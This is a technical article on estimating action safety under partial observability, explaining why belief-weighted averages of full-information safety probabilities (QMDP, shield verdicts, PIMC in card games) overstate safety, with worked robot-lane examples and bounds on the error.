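# Belief-weighted averages of state safety probabilities under partial observability

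## Hidden states, beliefs and the safety average

A belief-weighted average of state safety probabilities estimates how safe an action is when the agent taking it cannot see its own situation directly. For each situation the agent could be in, a designer calculates beforehand how likely the action is to end safely. At run time, the agent multiplies each of these probabilities by the probability it currently gives to that situation, then adds the results. The average is used in robot planning and in safe reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward while keeping it out of harm), where runtime filters use it to decide which actions to allow. It takes little computation and looks like an ordinary expected value, but it is usually too high because the safety probabilities tend to assume that the agent can see which situation it is in.

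### States, readings and beliefs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of decision-making when outcomes are uncertain and the agent can observe the full state. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition probability T(s,a,s′) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. It is called "Markov" because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

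A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, has the same parts, but the agent cannot see the state. It receives an observation o instead, and a sensor model Z(o|s) gives the probability of o when the true state is s. The techniques come from operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) applied them to agents in AI in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Hauskrecht (2000) points out in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that physicians face this kind of problem. The disease is the state, symptoms and test results are the observations, and the physician can wait, order more tests or operate. Operating on the wrong diagnosis or waiting too long for the right one may harm the patient.

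The "sensor" can include several processing steps. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) considers an aircraft that taxis by camera, with a neural network that assigns each image one of a finite set of labels. Z covers every step from the aircraft's true position to the label, and is represented as a table of how often each label occurs in each position. The table is estimated from labelled images, so its entries have sampling error, and the paper puts intervals around them for this reason. In other models, such as the one in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2008), the observation also depends on the last action. This dependence matters whenever some actions gather information and others do not.

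The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and the belief b(s) is the probability of state s given that history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(s′) = Z(o|s′) · Σₛ T(s,a,s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o|b,a)

The sum moves the belief forward through the dynamics, the factor Z weights each state by how well it fits the reading, and the division makes the result add up to one.

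Suppose a warehouse robot assigns probability 0.20 to a worker being in the next aisle. While the robot moves, a worker in the aisle stays there with probability 0.90, and a worker outside it walks in with probability 0.10. Before any new reading, the belief that a worker is in the aisle is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.26. The robot's detector fires with probability 0.85 if the worker is there and 0.15 if not. If it fires, the weights for the worker being present and absent are 0.26 × 0.85 = 0.221 and 0.74 × 0.15 = 0.111. Dividing the first by their sum gives a belief of 0.67, so the odds that the worker is there are only about two to one, even though the detector is fairly good. If it does not fire, the belief drops to 0.06.

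An agent can discard its history and keep only its belief without losing any useful information, provided T and Z are correct. Hauskrecht mentions an exception for systems in which observations or actions are delayed.

### What counts as success, and for whom

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) expresses safety as a "reach-avoid" specification, which requires reaching a goal without entering a bad state on the way. Other work only requires avoiding the bad states. Over a fixed number of moves, each run either meets the specification or fails it. So if the designer gives a reward of one for success and zero otherwise, with no discount, the expected reward used in standard planning theory equals the probability of success.

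For an agent that sees the state, the calculation runs backwards from the end. With no moves left, P*(s) is 1 if the run has succeeded in s and 0 if it has not. With moves left,

Q*(s,a) = Σₛ′ T(s,a,s′) P*(s′)

P*(s) = maxₐ Q*(s,a)

where the P* on the right of the upper line has one move fewer to go. A collision state keeps P* = 0 for good. These are the state success probabilities, and they belong to a full-information policy, meaning a rule that picks its actions from the true state.

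A real agent only has executable policies, which pick actions from the history or, equivalently, from the belief. The best chance that any of them achieves is the true safety probability:

V*(b) = maxₐ Σₒ Pr(o|b,a) V*(b′)

Here b′ is the updated belief after action a and observation o, with one fewer move remaining. When no moves remain, V*(b) is the total belief assigned to successful states. The formula for P* takes the maximum separately for each state, while the formula for V* has to use one action for every state the agent still considers possible. A safety engineer wants V* but can readily get only P* and Q*.

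### Shields

A shield is a runtime filter between an agent and its environment. It blocks actions that look too unsafe. The agent can be an unverified neural network, since the shield checks its actions for safety.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, built a shield for fully visible states. They keep only the parts of the MDP that matter for safety, which in their experiments makes the model at least ten orders of magnitude smaller. They then use a model checker, a program that computes the probability that a model satisfies a stated property, to build a lookup table of the lowest achievable risk of a violation after each action in each state. The shield's cut-off is relative to the risk of the safest action. At a setting of 0.5, if the safest action carries a risk of 1 per cent, the shield allows any action with a risk of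 up to 2 per cent. It always allows the safest action, so the agent always has a move.

The other common design is an absolute cut-off. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019), a model checker computes the probability of reaching the goal safely for every state and action before learning starts, and the car may take only actions whose probability is above a threshold. If no action qualifies, the car takes the safest one.

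Both designs yield a list of admissible actions for each state. An agent with noisy sensors does not know which list applies, and the usual remedy is to average over the lists.

### Three averages that look alike

The simplest version averages the state success probabilities:

Σₛ b(s) P*(s)

Hauskrecht calls this the MDP approximation and traces it to Åström (1965) and Lovejoy (1993), while Ross and colleagues credit it to the 1995 paper that introduced QMDP. The approximation gives a single value for the agent's whole situation. Since each state contributes the value of its own best action, the result may not match the value of anything the agent could do.

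QMDP averages first and picks the action afterwards:

maxₐ Σₛ b(s) Q*(s,a)

The QMDP approximation comes from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. It chooses a single action for all the possible states, but Q* uses P* from the following move onward, and P* assumes that the agent can see the state. Ross and colleagues describe this as treating partial observability as if it vanished after one step. An action that gathers information therefore gets no credit for doing so, because the calculation already assumes the agent will have that information.

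The admissibility average replaces the success probability by a verdict:

Σₛ b(s) · (1 if a is admissible in s, otherwise 0)

The safety average is the probability, under the belief, that a shield with access to the true state would allow the action. Scarbro and Mangal use it in their Single-Belief shield, which keeps one Bayesian belief and allows an action when this probability is at least a threshold β. They present this shield as new. An older, related shield, which they call the Observation shield, computes a new belief at each step using only a uniform prior and the current observation.

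The admissibility average is the total belief in states where an action meets the safety cut-off, which can differ greatly from the action's chance of success. If the cut-off is 0.90 and an action succeeds with probability 0.89 in every state, its admissibility average is 0 because it fails the test in every state. Its QMDP score, which averages Q* over the belief, is 0.89. Raising the success probability to 0.91 in every state raises the QMDP score to 0.91 and the admissibility average to 1.

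The two averages can also rank actions in opposite order. If a rival action is certain to succeed in states that hold 0.60 of the belief and certain to fail in the rest, it scores 0.60 on both. It ranks below the steady 0.89 action under QMDP, but above it under the admissibility average, where the steady action scores 0. A threshold of 0.95 therefore means different things on the two scales. Applied to the average of Q*, it requires an estimated chance of success of at least 0.95, while β = 0.95 requires the agent to be at least 95% sure that the action would pass the state-level test.

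How much this matters depends on the admissibility test. In Scarbro and Mangal's four benchmarks, an action is admissible only if it is certain to keep the system inside a safe set of states for the next step. A verdict of 1 therefore means there is no risk of leaving the set in that step, and the admissibility average cannot exceed the probability of staying inside it for that step. A laxer test could give a verdict of 1 despite some risk, so the average could exceed that probability.

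### Averages fed by neural networks

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) arrives at a belief-weighted average in a different way. A neural network takes the current image as input and outputs probabilities for a few facts. In the paper's driving example, these are an obstacle in front (0.8), on the left (0.2) and on the right (0.5). Each combination of true and false facts is a "possible world", so there are eight worlds, and a world's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts. The world with an obstacle only in front has probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.32.

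A short logic program then gives the probability that an action is safe in each world. One rule sets the chance of a crash at 0.9 if the car accelerates towards an obstacle in front. Worlds with such an obstacle have a total weight of 0.8, and accelerating in them has a 0.1 chance of being safe. The other worlds have a total weight of 0.2, and accelerating in them is safe. The overall probability that accelerating is safe is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28.

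This is the same sum that QMDP uses, with worlds in place of states and a one-step safety value in place of Q*. Yang and colleagues then multiply the policy's probability for each action by that action's safety and rescale the results to sum to one, rather than applying a threshold. If a policy accelerates half the time and brakes half the time, and braking is perfectly safe, the rescaled policy would accelerate about 22 per cent of the time (0.14 out of 0.64).

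The method does not need a full model of the environment. It also does no Bayes update, so the weights depend only on the current image. It treats facts as independent unless the programmer specifies otherwise. For example, suppose an obstacle blocks exactly one of two lanes. If the programmer writes this as two independent facts, each with probability 0.5, the program assigns probability 0.25 to both lanes being blocked and 0.25 to both being clear, even though neither can happen. The language has a construct for mutually exclusive alternatives that avoids this error, but the programmer has to remember to use it.

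A safety check can look further ahead, but the computation required grows quickly. When Yang and colleagues extended the check in a Pac-Man game from one step to four, the compiled program grew from 116 units to 373,676, and the time to evaluate it rose from 0.01 seconds to 27.39.

They also compared their agents with ones behind a shield that rounds every reading to 0 or 1. Their agents committed 24.5 per cent fewer violations with noisy sensors and 25.7 per cent fewer with perfect sensors, where there is no uncertainty to average over. Their method also trains the agent with a penalty for unsafe policies, and the noisy sensors were more than 99 per cent accurate, so I think the result is evidence for the training scheme but provides little evidence about the average.

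### Why the averages are popular

The main advantage of the safety average is that the hard computation is done once per state, offline. In Hauskrecht's test problem, a robot in a maze with 20 rooms, six actions and eight possible observations, one sweep of the backward calculation for visible states takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, or 6 × 20 × 20 = 2,400.

The exact calculation over beliefs must store a set of linear functions whose maximum at each belief is the value. If the set has k members before an update, it can have up to |A|kⁿ afterwards, where n is the number of observations. Starting from a single function, the maze allows 6 after one update, about ten million after two, and more than 10⁵⁶ after three. Most of these are redundant, but finding out which ones is itself intractable. Hauskrecht reports that three exact algorithms failed on this maze. For POMDPs in general,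 Ross and colleagues cite proofs that the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete, which means no efficient algorithm for it is known, and that the infinite-horizon problem is undecidable.

Once the table of Q* exists, choosing an action by QMDP takes one multiplication per state-action pair, or 120 in the maze. Hauskrecht found this the fastest of the controllers he built on values that assume a fully visible state, although searching one step ahead from the current belief tended to give better control. The online methods that Ross and colleagues survey use QMDP and similar quickly computed bounds to guide a forward search from the current belief.

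Another reason is that a team with a verified shield for visible states can keep it and add a belief tracker. Scarbro and Mangal start from a state-level shield because computing one directly over beliefs scales poorly when the sensor model is uncertain. Their method accepts any state-level shield, however it was made.

### A robot and two lanes

A small example lets us compare these numbers with the true values. A stationary obstacle blocks either the left or the right lane, with equal probability. A robot has to get past it within two moves and without a collision. The robot can pass on the left, pass on the right, wait, or look. Waiting is safe but gives no information. To look, the robot edges forward, which causes a collision with probability 0.05 and otherwise reveals the blocked lane.

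The starting state is either "obstacle left" or "obstacle right". The table gives Q* for the first move in each state, then the average of Q* at the 50:50 belief and the admissibility average with a state-level cut-off of 0.90.

| First move | Q* if obstacle left | Q* if obstacle right | Average of Q* | Admissibility average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass left | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pass right | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
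| Wait | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Look | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Waiting gets a 1 in both states because a robot that sees the obstacle can wait one move and then take the free lane. Looking gets 0.95 because such a robot gains nothing from it and still risks a collision. At the second move, the entries for passing stay the same, and those for waiting and looking fall to 0 because time has run out.

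P* is 1 in both states, so its average is also 1. QMDP also gives a value of 1 and selects waiting. The admissibility average is the same for waiting and looking. If the robot's belief is still 50:50 at the second move, the average of P* remains 1, but the QMDP value drops to 0.50 because the robot must now commit to a lane.

Without waiting as an option, QMDP chooses to look, by 0.95 to 0.50, even though a robot that could see the obstacle would pass at once without looking. Littman and colleagues had observed that QMDP never selects an information-gathering action in some problems, and Hauskrecht adds in a footnote that this is not true of every problem. In the two-lane problem, QMDP looks only when looking happens to be the best hedge between the two states.

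## When the average is exact and why it usually overstates safety

In the two-lane problem the average of P* is 1, but no robot with those sensors can succeed every time. The error comes from the values being averaged. The same average is exact if those values all describe one policy that the agent can carry out.

### One policy, chosen in advance

Take an executable policy π and write P_π(s) for the probability that the run succeeds if the agent follows π from now on and the true state is s. By the law of total probability, the chance of an event is its chance in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. Here the cases are the possible states, so the safety of π at belief b is

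V_π(b) = Σₛ b(s) P_π(s)

This equality is exact, but it requires a correct belief (a later section drops that assumption) and a policy π that the agent can execute. If two states share the same history, π must do the same thing in both, because the agent cannot tell them apart.

P_π(s) already accounts for sensor noise. If the obstacle is on the left, for example, P_π(s) covers every reading the robot might get, including misleading ones, and what π does after each. The policy "look, then pass on the free side" succeeds with probability 0.95 in either state, so its average is 0.95. "Pass left" succeeds with probability 0 if the obstacle is on the left and 1 if it is on the right, so its average is 0.5. "Wait, then pass left" has the same average. Each average is the policy's true success probability.

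Hauskrecht states the result for finite-state controllers. Such a controller has a finite set of memory states, each with an assigned action, and a rule that picks the next memory state after each observation. From a given memory state, the controller's value is linear in the belief. Solving one system of linear equations gives the value for every pair of hidden state and memory state, with one equation per pair. His example has two hidden states and four memory states, so it needs eight equations. A controller with ten memory states for his 20-room maze would need 200, which a computer can solve easily, so the exact average takes little computation once the policy has been chosen.

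### The maximum in the wrong place

The error enters when the designer has not chosen a policy and uses the best one for each state instead. For every π and every s, P_π(s) is at most the largest value that any executable policy reaches from s. Multiply both sides by b(s) and add up over the states. Since the result holds for every π, it holds for the best one:

V*(b) = max_π Σₛ b(s) P_π(s) ≤ Σₛ b(s) max_π P_π(s)

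On the left-hand side, the agent chooses one policy and uses it in every possible state. On the right-hand side, the agent learns the state before choosing. "Pass right" is perfectly safe when the obstacle is on the left, and "pass left" is perfectly safe when it is on the right, so the right-hand side is 1. But the robot doesn't know which of the two policies to use, because it doesn't know where the obstacle is.

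The average of P* is at least as large as the right-hand side above, because P*(s) describes an agent that sees the state at every move. An agent that learns only its starting state must rely on its sensors afterwards.

*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) contains a small problem that helps separate the effect of assuming the agent knows the present state from the effect of assuming it will know later ones. The hidden state is x or y with equal probability. The agent can guess the state, which ends the game and earns a reward of 1 if the guess is right, or it can wait. During a wait, the state switches with probability 0.2, and the agent never receives an informative reading. Suppose we change the rules so that the agent must wait exactly once before guessing. It is then right with probability 0.5 if it has no information, 0.8 if it knows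 only the starting state, and 1 if it sees the state throughout. The average of P* therefore overstates the chance of success by 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from assuming the agent knows the present state and 0.2 from assuming it will know the later one.

The inequality also has a geometric form. With two states, the success probability of any fixed policy is a straight line in the belief. V* is the highest of these lines at each point, so its graph lies on or below the straight line joining its two ends, where the agent is certain. That straight line is the average of P*. In the two-lane problem, let p be the belief that the obstacle is on the left. Then V* is the largest of p, 1 − p and 0.95, while the average of P* is 1 for every p. The overstatement is 0.05 for any p between 0.05 and 0.95 and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A robot that is 98 per cent sure of the lane should pass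 at once, since looking carries a 5 per cent risk and its chance of being wrong is only 2 per cent. The next section covers problems where the overstatement can be much larger.

### What QMDP gets wrong in the two lanes

A small overstatement, such as 0.05, matters more when a rule uses the inflated numbers to choose actions, as QMDP does. The table compares QMDP's scores at the 50:50 belief with the true values. The true value of a first move is the robot's chance of success if it makes that move and then acts as well as its sensors allow.

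| First move | QMDP score | True value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass left | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pass right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Wait | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Look | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

QMDP scores three of the four moves correctly, but it overestimates waiting and therefore selects it. A rule that takes the highest of several scores tends to select an inflated one. The robot waits, learns nothing, picks a lane at random on its second move and crashes half the time. QMDP had given waiting a success probability of 1, while another move would have succeeded with probability 0.95.

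QMDP usually overstates safety because the formula for Q* contains the transition probabilities T and the values P* but no sensor model Z. It would therefore produce the same scores for a robot with a perfect camera and for one whose camera is unplugged. With the camera unplugged, looking still scores 0.95, although its true value falls to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475.

QMDP picks looking when the robot cannot wait, so Ross and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they call information-gathering actions always suboptimal under QMDP. But QMDP would also pick looking with a broken camera, when passing blind is better (0.5 against 0.475).

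Suppose that while the robot waits, its detector identifies the blocked lane correctly 80 per cent of the time. Starting from 50:50, Bayes' rule makes the robot 80 per cent confident in the detector's answer, so it takes the other lane and succeeds with probability 0.8. QMDP still scores waiting at 1, as it would if the detector were right 51 or 99 per cent of the time. The overstatement has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2, but choosing to wait is still wrong until the detector is 95 per cent accurate, at which point waiting is as good as looking.

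The outcome can be worse without a deadline. In the original guessing problem from Krale and colleagues, the agent may wait as often as it likes, and a discount factor γ of at least 0.9 makes later rewards count for slightly less. QMDP scores waiting at γ and guessing at 0.5, so the agent waits. Waiting leaves the belief at 50:50, so the scores are the same at every step. An agent that follows them never guesses and earns nothing, when guessing immediately would have earned 0.5 on average.

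The admissibility average has the same problem because the shield verdicts it averages also assume that the obstacle will be visible on the next move.

### The order of the upper bounds

Hauskrecht proposed a way to put some of the sensor model back at moderate cost, which he called the fast informed bound. He also proved that the four quantities always fall in the same order:

V*(b) ≤ fast informed bound ≤ QMDP ≤ average of P*

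The proof consists of moving one symbol. Each method works backwards through time by repeating one step. Let α be a plan for the remaining moves and α(s′) the estimated chance of success if the agent follows that plan from s′. The exact step is

maxₐ Σₒ max_α Σₛ Σₛ′ b(s) T(s,a,s′) Z(o|s′) α(s′)

The step for the fast informed bound is

maxₐ Σₛ b(s) Σₒ max_α Σₛ′ T(s,a,s′) Z(o|s′) α(s′)

For QMDP it is

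maxₐ Σₛ b(s) Σₛ′ T(s,a,s′) max_α α(s′)

and for the average of P* it is

Σₛ b(s) maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s,a,s′) max_α α(s′)

In each successive line, a maximum moves to the right past a sum. The maximum of a sum is never larger than the sum of the maxima, so each move never lowers the result. Z drops out in the QMDP line because the best plan there depends only on s′, so its value is the same for every observation, and the probabilities Z(o|s′) sum to one over all observations.

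When the agent chooses, it knows everything to the left of a maximum. In the exact step, it picks its next plan knowing only the latest observation and its old belief. Under the fast informed bound, it also knows s, the state it has just left, which Krale and colleagues describe as seeing the state with a delay of one time step. Under QMDP, the agent will see the new state s′ without delay, and under the average of P*, it already sees the present state before its first move. As Hauskrecht explains, less information cannot lead to a better solution.

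The fast informed bound is more accurate than QMDP but requires more computation. One backward sweep takes on the order of |A|²|S|² operations times the number of observations. In the 20-room maze, that is 115,200 operations, compared with 2,400 for QMDP.

Whether the fast informed bound helps depends on how quickly old information becomes outdated. It does not help in the two-lane problem because the obstacle is stationary, so learning where it was one move ago is as good as seeing it now, and waiting still scores 1. If the obstacle instead changes lanes with probability 0.2 whenever the robot waits, QMDP still scores waiting at 1 and the fast informed bound scores it at 0.8, while the true value of waiting is 0.5. Looking still scores 0.95 under both, so a robot using the fast informed bound now makes the right choice, even though its estimate for waiting is still far too high.

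In the guessing problem, a tighter bound does not correct the decision. The fast informed bound scores waiting at 0.8γ, well above the 0.5 for guessing. Krale and colleagues introduce a *tighter informed bound*, under which the agent sees the state two steps late. An agent that waits twice would then learn its starting state, which matches the present one with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so waiting scores 0.68γ². With γ at 0.9 or above, that is at least 0.55, still higher than guessing. They found the new bound tighter than the old one on a large range of benchmarks, with a reasonable amount of extra computation, but they also show that increasing the delay further would require much more. When a hidden fact never changes, such as the position of a parked car, an agent with enough moves would still learn it in time to act under any fixed delay. If the lane robot has three moves instead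 of two, a two-step delay again makes waiting look perfect.

All four numbers are upper bounds, so they can show that an action is too dangerous. If an action's QMDP score is 0.90 and the requirement is 0.95, no executable policy that starts with that action can meet the requirement, and a shield is right to block it. A score of 0.97 does not establish that the action is safe enough.

Ordinary reinforcement learning routinely discounts future rewards, so a Q* taken from it can understate safety. Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, prove that a discounted value understates the best probability of reaching a target whenever this takes more than one step. If the best policy succeeds with probability p after n steps, the discounted value can be as low as γⁿp. With γ = 0.95, a task that takes 20 steps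 and always succeeds would score 0.36. Because QMDP usually overstates safety and discounting lowers the score, a discounted QMDP score may fall on either side of the true safety probability. Over a fixed number of moves, the discount can be left out, and the ordering above still holds. Ho and colleagues point out that without a deadline, the usual undiscounted updates may fail to bring an upper bound down to the true value, because the agent can circle through the same beliefs indefinitely.

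### The same error at the card table

People who write card-game programs ran into this problem independently. A bridge program cannot see the other hands. The popular workaround, Perfect Information Monte Carlo (PIMC), deals the unseen cards at random in ways that fit what the program knows, solves each deal as if all the cards lay face up, and plays the card with the best average result. If there were only one player and the random deals followed the player's belief, PIMC would be a sampled version of QMDP, because its averages would approach Σₛ b(s) Q*(s,a) as the number of deals grew.

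Frank and Basin studied search algorithms of this kind on bridge in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (1996). Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* (2010), credit the 1998 version of that paper with identifying two errors that persist however many deals the program samples. The first is *strategy fusion*, in which the program assumes it can use a different strategy in each deal, although it cannot tell the deals apart. In the notation used here, it replaces max_π Σₛ with Σₛ max_π. The second, *non-locality*, arises because an opponent with private information can steer the game towards positions that suit them. It has no counterpart when the agent faces only chance.

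Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024), in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, formally define a policy as creating strategy fusion if it prescribes different behaviour for two histories that the player cannot distinguish. Their example is a form of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses secretly and can also leave for a payoff of −0.6. Playing is worth 0 on average. But a program that solves the game separately for each secret choice lets the second player answer rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, so it calculates that playing is worth −1, and leaves. Strategy fusion makes the first player too pessimistic here because the program gives the opponent knowledge it cannot have. The safety averages err upwards because the agent is the only player in them, so the agent receives the impossible knowledge.

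Strategy fusion does not always lead to a bad move. Long and colleagues describe a game with two possible worlds that the player cannot tell apart. Moving right wins in both. Moving left leads to a second choice, where one option wins only in world 1 and the other only in world 2. PIMC scores left and right as equally good, although only right is safe. According to Long and colleagues, a mistake requires one part of the game to have options that each do well in the worlds where the other does badly, and another part to have a move that is reliably better. If moving right lost instead, PIMC would correctly go left but still overestimate that move's chance of winning.

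An overestimate does a card player no harm if it leaves the ranking of moves unchanged. It can matter for a shield with an absolute cut-off, which compares the estimate itself with a threshold. If the lane robot could not look, every remaining first move would have a true value of 0.5, so waiting would be as good as any other. But waiting would still score 1, so a shield that requires 0.95 would let the robot continue despite a 50% chance of a crash, when its designer might have wanted it to stop and call for help. I would therefore be careful about treating the success of PIMC in games as evidence that the average is safe to use in a shield.

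Long and colleagues recount that GIB, a bridge program built around PIMC, reached roughly the level of human experts by 2001, although the standard textbook by Russell and Norvig dismissed the method as "averaging over clairvoyancy". *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) gives more direct evidence of the method's weaknesses. On a large set of bridge problems, Monte Carlo sampling solved 66 per cent, while one of the paper's own algorithms solved over 95 per cent and revealed five errors in the expert text that had supplied the problems. The gap cannot be attributed entirely to strategy fusion, since bridge has opponents and PIMC also suffers from non-locality.

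The remedies resemble those in planning. Arjonilla and colleagues' program searches the first d moves under the real information constraints, then applies the full-information evaluation. Setting d = 1 gives ordinary PIMC. They prove that increasing d never increases the number of situations in which the program relies on information it could not have, and that in a finite game some depth eliminates all such situations. In the two-lane problem, d = 2 is enough because the search then accounts for the robot having to choose a lane blind after waiting, and the estimate for waiting drops from 1 to 0.5. However, their measure counts situations rather than lost probability, so a lower count does not show how much closer the estimate is to the truth. Their method also needs more samples and computation as d grows.

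Other programs search a single tree in which each node groups all the states the player cannot tell apart. *MAPLE* (2026) describes this approach, information-set Monte Carlo tree search, as the response to methods that search each sampled world independently. The algorithm in *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (2019) also removes strategy fusion, given enough time, but does so by assuming that the opponents can see all the cards.

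### When the average can be trusted

The proof of the inequality also says when it becomes an equality. The average of P* exceeds the value of an executable policy π by

Σₛ b(s) (P*(s) − P_π(s))

No term in this sum can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. The average of P* is therefore exact if and only if some executable policy does as well as a full-information policy in every possible state.

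This condition is easiest to meet when no choices are left. Once a vehicle has locked itself into an emergency stop, there is only one policy, and the average gives its safety exactly. With even one choice left, the average of P* can overstate safety, as it does on the lane robot's last move, where it is still 1. QMDP's score of 0.5 is correct there because no further moves follow.

The condition also holds if the same policy is best in every possible state. If the road had a third lane that was certain to be clear, the robot could take it whichever of the other two was blocked. The best policies need to agree for as long as the agent cannot tell the states apart, not only on the next action. With only two lanes, waiting is a best first move for a robot that can see the obstacle, whichever side it is on. The average is still wrong because the best policies differ one move later, when a robot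 that cannot see the obstacle still does not know which lane is blocked.

Finally, the agent may learn the state before it matters. QMDP is exact for looking because the robot then knows which lane is free, and it would be exact for every action if they all had that effect. The agent only needs to learn as much of the state as determines what to do next. The average of P* needs a stronger condition than QMDP to be exact, because it also assumes that the first action can depend on the present state.

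Long and colleagues' work on games suggests how much the timing of information matters. They generated artificial games, varying how quickly hidden information came out, how often the last choice mattered and how far the game favoured one side, and compared PIMC with a near-optimal player. PIMC did worst when the last choice often decided the game. They suggest this is probably because PIMC, like the lane robot, evaluates early moves as if the critical decision will always come later, with full knowledge, so the early moves appear unimportant.

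In trick-taking games, by contrast, every card played reveals some information. Long and colleagues tested PIMC on 3,000 games of skat, a German card game, that were still undecided with three tricks to go. In these games, PIMC lost an average of 0.42 tournament points per deal compared with a much more thorough solver. Since only about 15 per cent of games are undecided at that stage, the loss over all deals was 0.063 points, or 11.3 over a tournament of 180 deals, where the results have a standard deviation of 778. The test covered only endgames, in which most of the cards are already on the table, and the thorough solver is not guaranteed to be optimal in a three-player game. Still, the result fits the theory that the average does little harm if the facts are revealed before the agent has to act on them.

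### Tables from a controller that could see everything

The upper-bound results assume that each state's safety probability is the best achievable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* provides a table that meets this assumption, apart from the error from dividing the road into a grid, because its backward calculation uses the best later action in every state. A team might instead run an existing controller in simulation, feed it the true state, and record how often it succeeds from each starting point. The resulting table looks similar, but its belief-weighted average is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the real system's safety probability.

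Suppose a robot approaches a worker who is equally likely to be far away or near, and the robot chooses its speed once. The success probabilities are as follows.

| | Full speed | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Worker far | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Worker near | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The controller drives at full speed if the worker is far and slowly if the worker is near. In tests with perfect perception, it scores 0.90 and 0.99, for an average of 0.945.

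Suppose the robot uses a detector that mistakes a far worker for a near one 20 per cent of the time and makes no other errors. These mistakes slow the robot down when it would otherwise have driven too fast, which raises its success probability with a far worker to 0.92 and the overall figure to 0.955. A detector with the opposite fault, which mistakes a near worker for a far one 20 per cent of the time, lowers the success probability with a near worker to 0.912 and the overall figure to 0.906. The table's 0.945 is therefore too low for the first system and too high for the second.

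The average is also neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true safety probability V*. Driving slowly whatever the detector shows succeeds with probability 0.995, well above the table's average. In the two-lane problem the average is too high. A controller that sees the obstacle and takes the free lane succeeds with probability 1 in both states, so the average is 1, while V* is 0.95.

Testing the controller with its real perception system in the loop, starting from each state in turn, removes the bias. The results estimate P_π(s), and their belief-weighted average estimates the safety of that controller. If the controller has memory, the table needs an entry for each combination of state and memory. The state also has to include anything that makes sensor errors persist. If low sun blinds the camera in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. A simulation that draws a new error independently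 for every frame will let the simulated robot recover from mistakes that a real robot would repeat.

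## How large the overstatement can be, and how to bound it

In the two-lane problem, the average of P* exceeds the true safety probability by only 0.05. Small changes to that problem leave the average at 1 while the robot's real chance of success falls below half a per cent. The size of the overstatement depends on how often the agent has to act without knowing the relevant facts and on how much each wrong action lowers its chance of success.

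### Adding up the losses

Suppose the belief b is correct and the run lasts a fixed number of moves. Call P*(s) − Q*(s,a) the loss from taking action a in state s, where both terms assume the same number of moves remaining. The loss is how much an agent that fully observes the state would reduce its probability of success by taking a instead of its best action. It is never negative, and it is zero if a is a best action in s.

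For any executable policy π,

Σₛ b(s) P*(s) − V_π(b) = Σₜ E[P*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ,aₜ)]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the true state and the agent's action at move t, and E is the average over runs in which the agent follows π. The proof uses the fact that Q*(sₜ,aₜ) is the expected value of P* at the next state, so each loss is the expected drop in P* from one state to the next. When we add up the drops, only P* at the start minus P* at the end remains. The expected value of P* at the start is the belief-weighted average. P* at the end is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it did not, so its expected value is V_π(b). Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the performance-difference identity.

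In the two-lane problem, "look, then pass on the free side" loses 0.05 on the first move and nothing on the second. "Wait, then guess" loses nothing by waiting and loses 1 on the guess half the time, so its expected total loss is 0.5. These totals, 0.05 and 0.5, match the overstatements found earlier.

The QMDP score for an action already includes the loss on the first move, so its error is the sum of the losses from the second move onward. QMDP therefore gives the correct score for looking, but its score for waiting leaves out the entire loss from the guess that follows.

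No loss exceeds 1, and an action that is optimal for the true state has no loss. The overstatement is therefore at most the sum, over all moves, of the probability that the agent's action is not optimal for the true state. The probability of taking at least one such action during the run is also an upper limit, and usually a smaller one, because a run can fail only once. For "wait, then guess", both limits equal 0.5, which is the exact overstatement. For looking, both equal 1 because a robot that could see the obstacle would never look, even though the loss from looking is only 0.05.

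A designer who knows that no wrong action lowers the probability of staying safe by more than δ can get a tighter bound on the overstatement by multiplying δ by the expected number of wrong actions. If a robot makes 100 moves, gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and each wrong move lowers that probability by at most 0.02, the belief-weighted average overstates the robot's safety by at most 0.02.

The true state is known in a simulator, so a team can run its controller on noisy readings and record the loss at every move. The total loss per run, averaged over all runs, estimates the overstatement. Counting successes in the same runs would give V_π more directly, but the recorded losses also show where the loss occurs. For example, nearly all of it may occur at one blind corner.

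### When the error multiplies

Suppose only one of n lanes is free, each lane is equally likely to be the free one, and the robot must pass immediately without looking. The average of P* is 1, but the true probability is 1/n. As with two lanes, QMDP is correct for this last move but gives 1 if the robot first has to wait.

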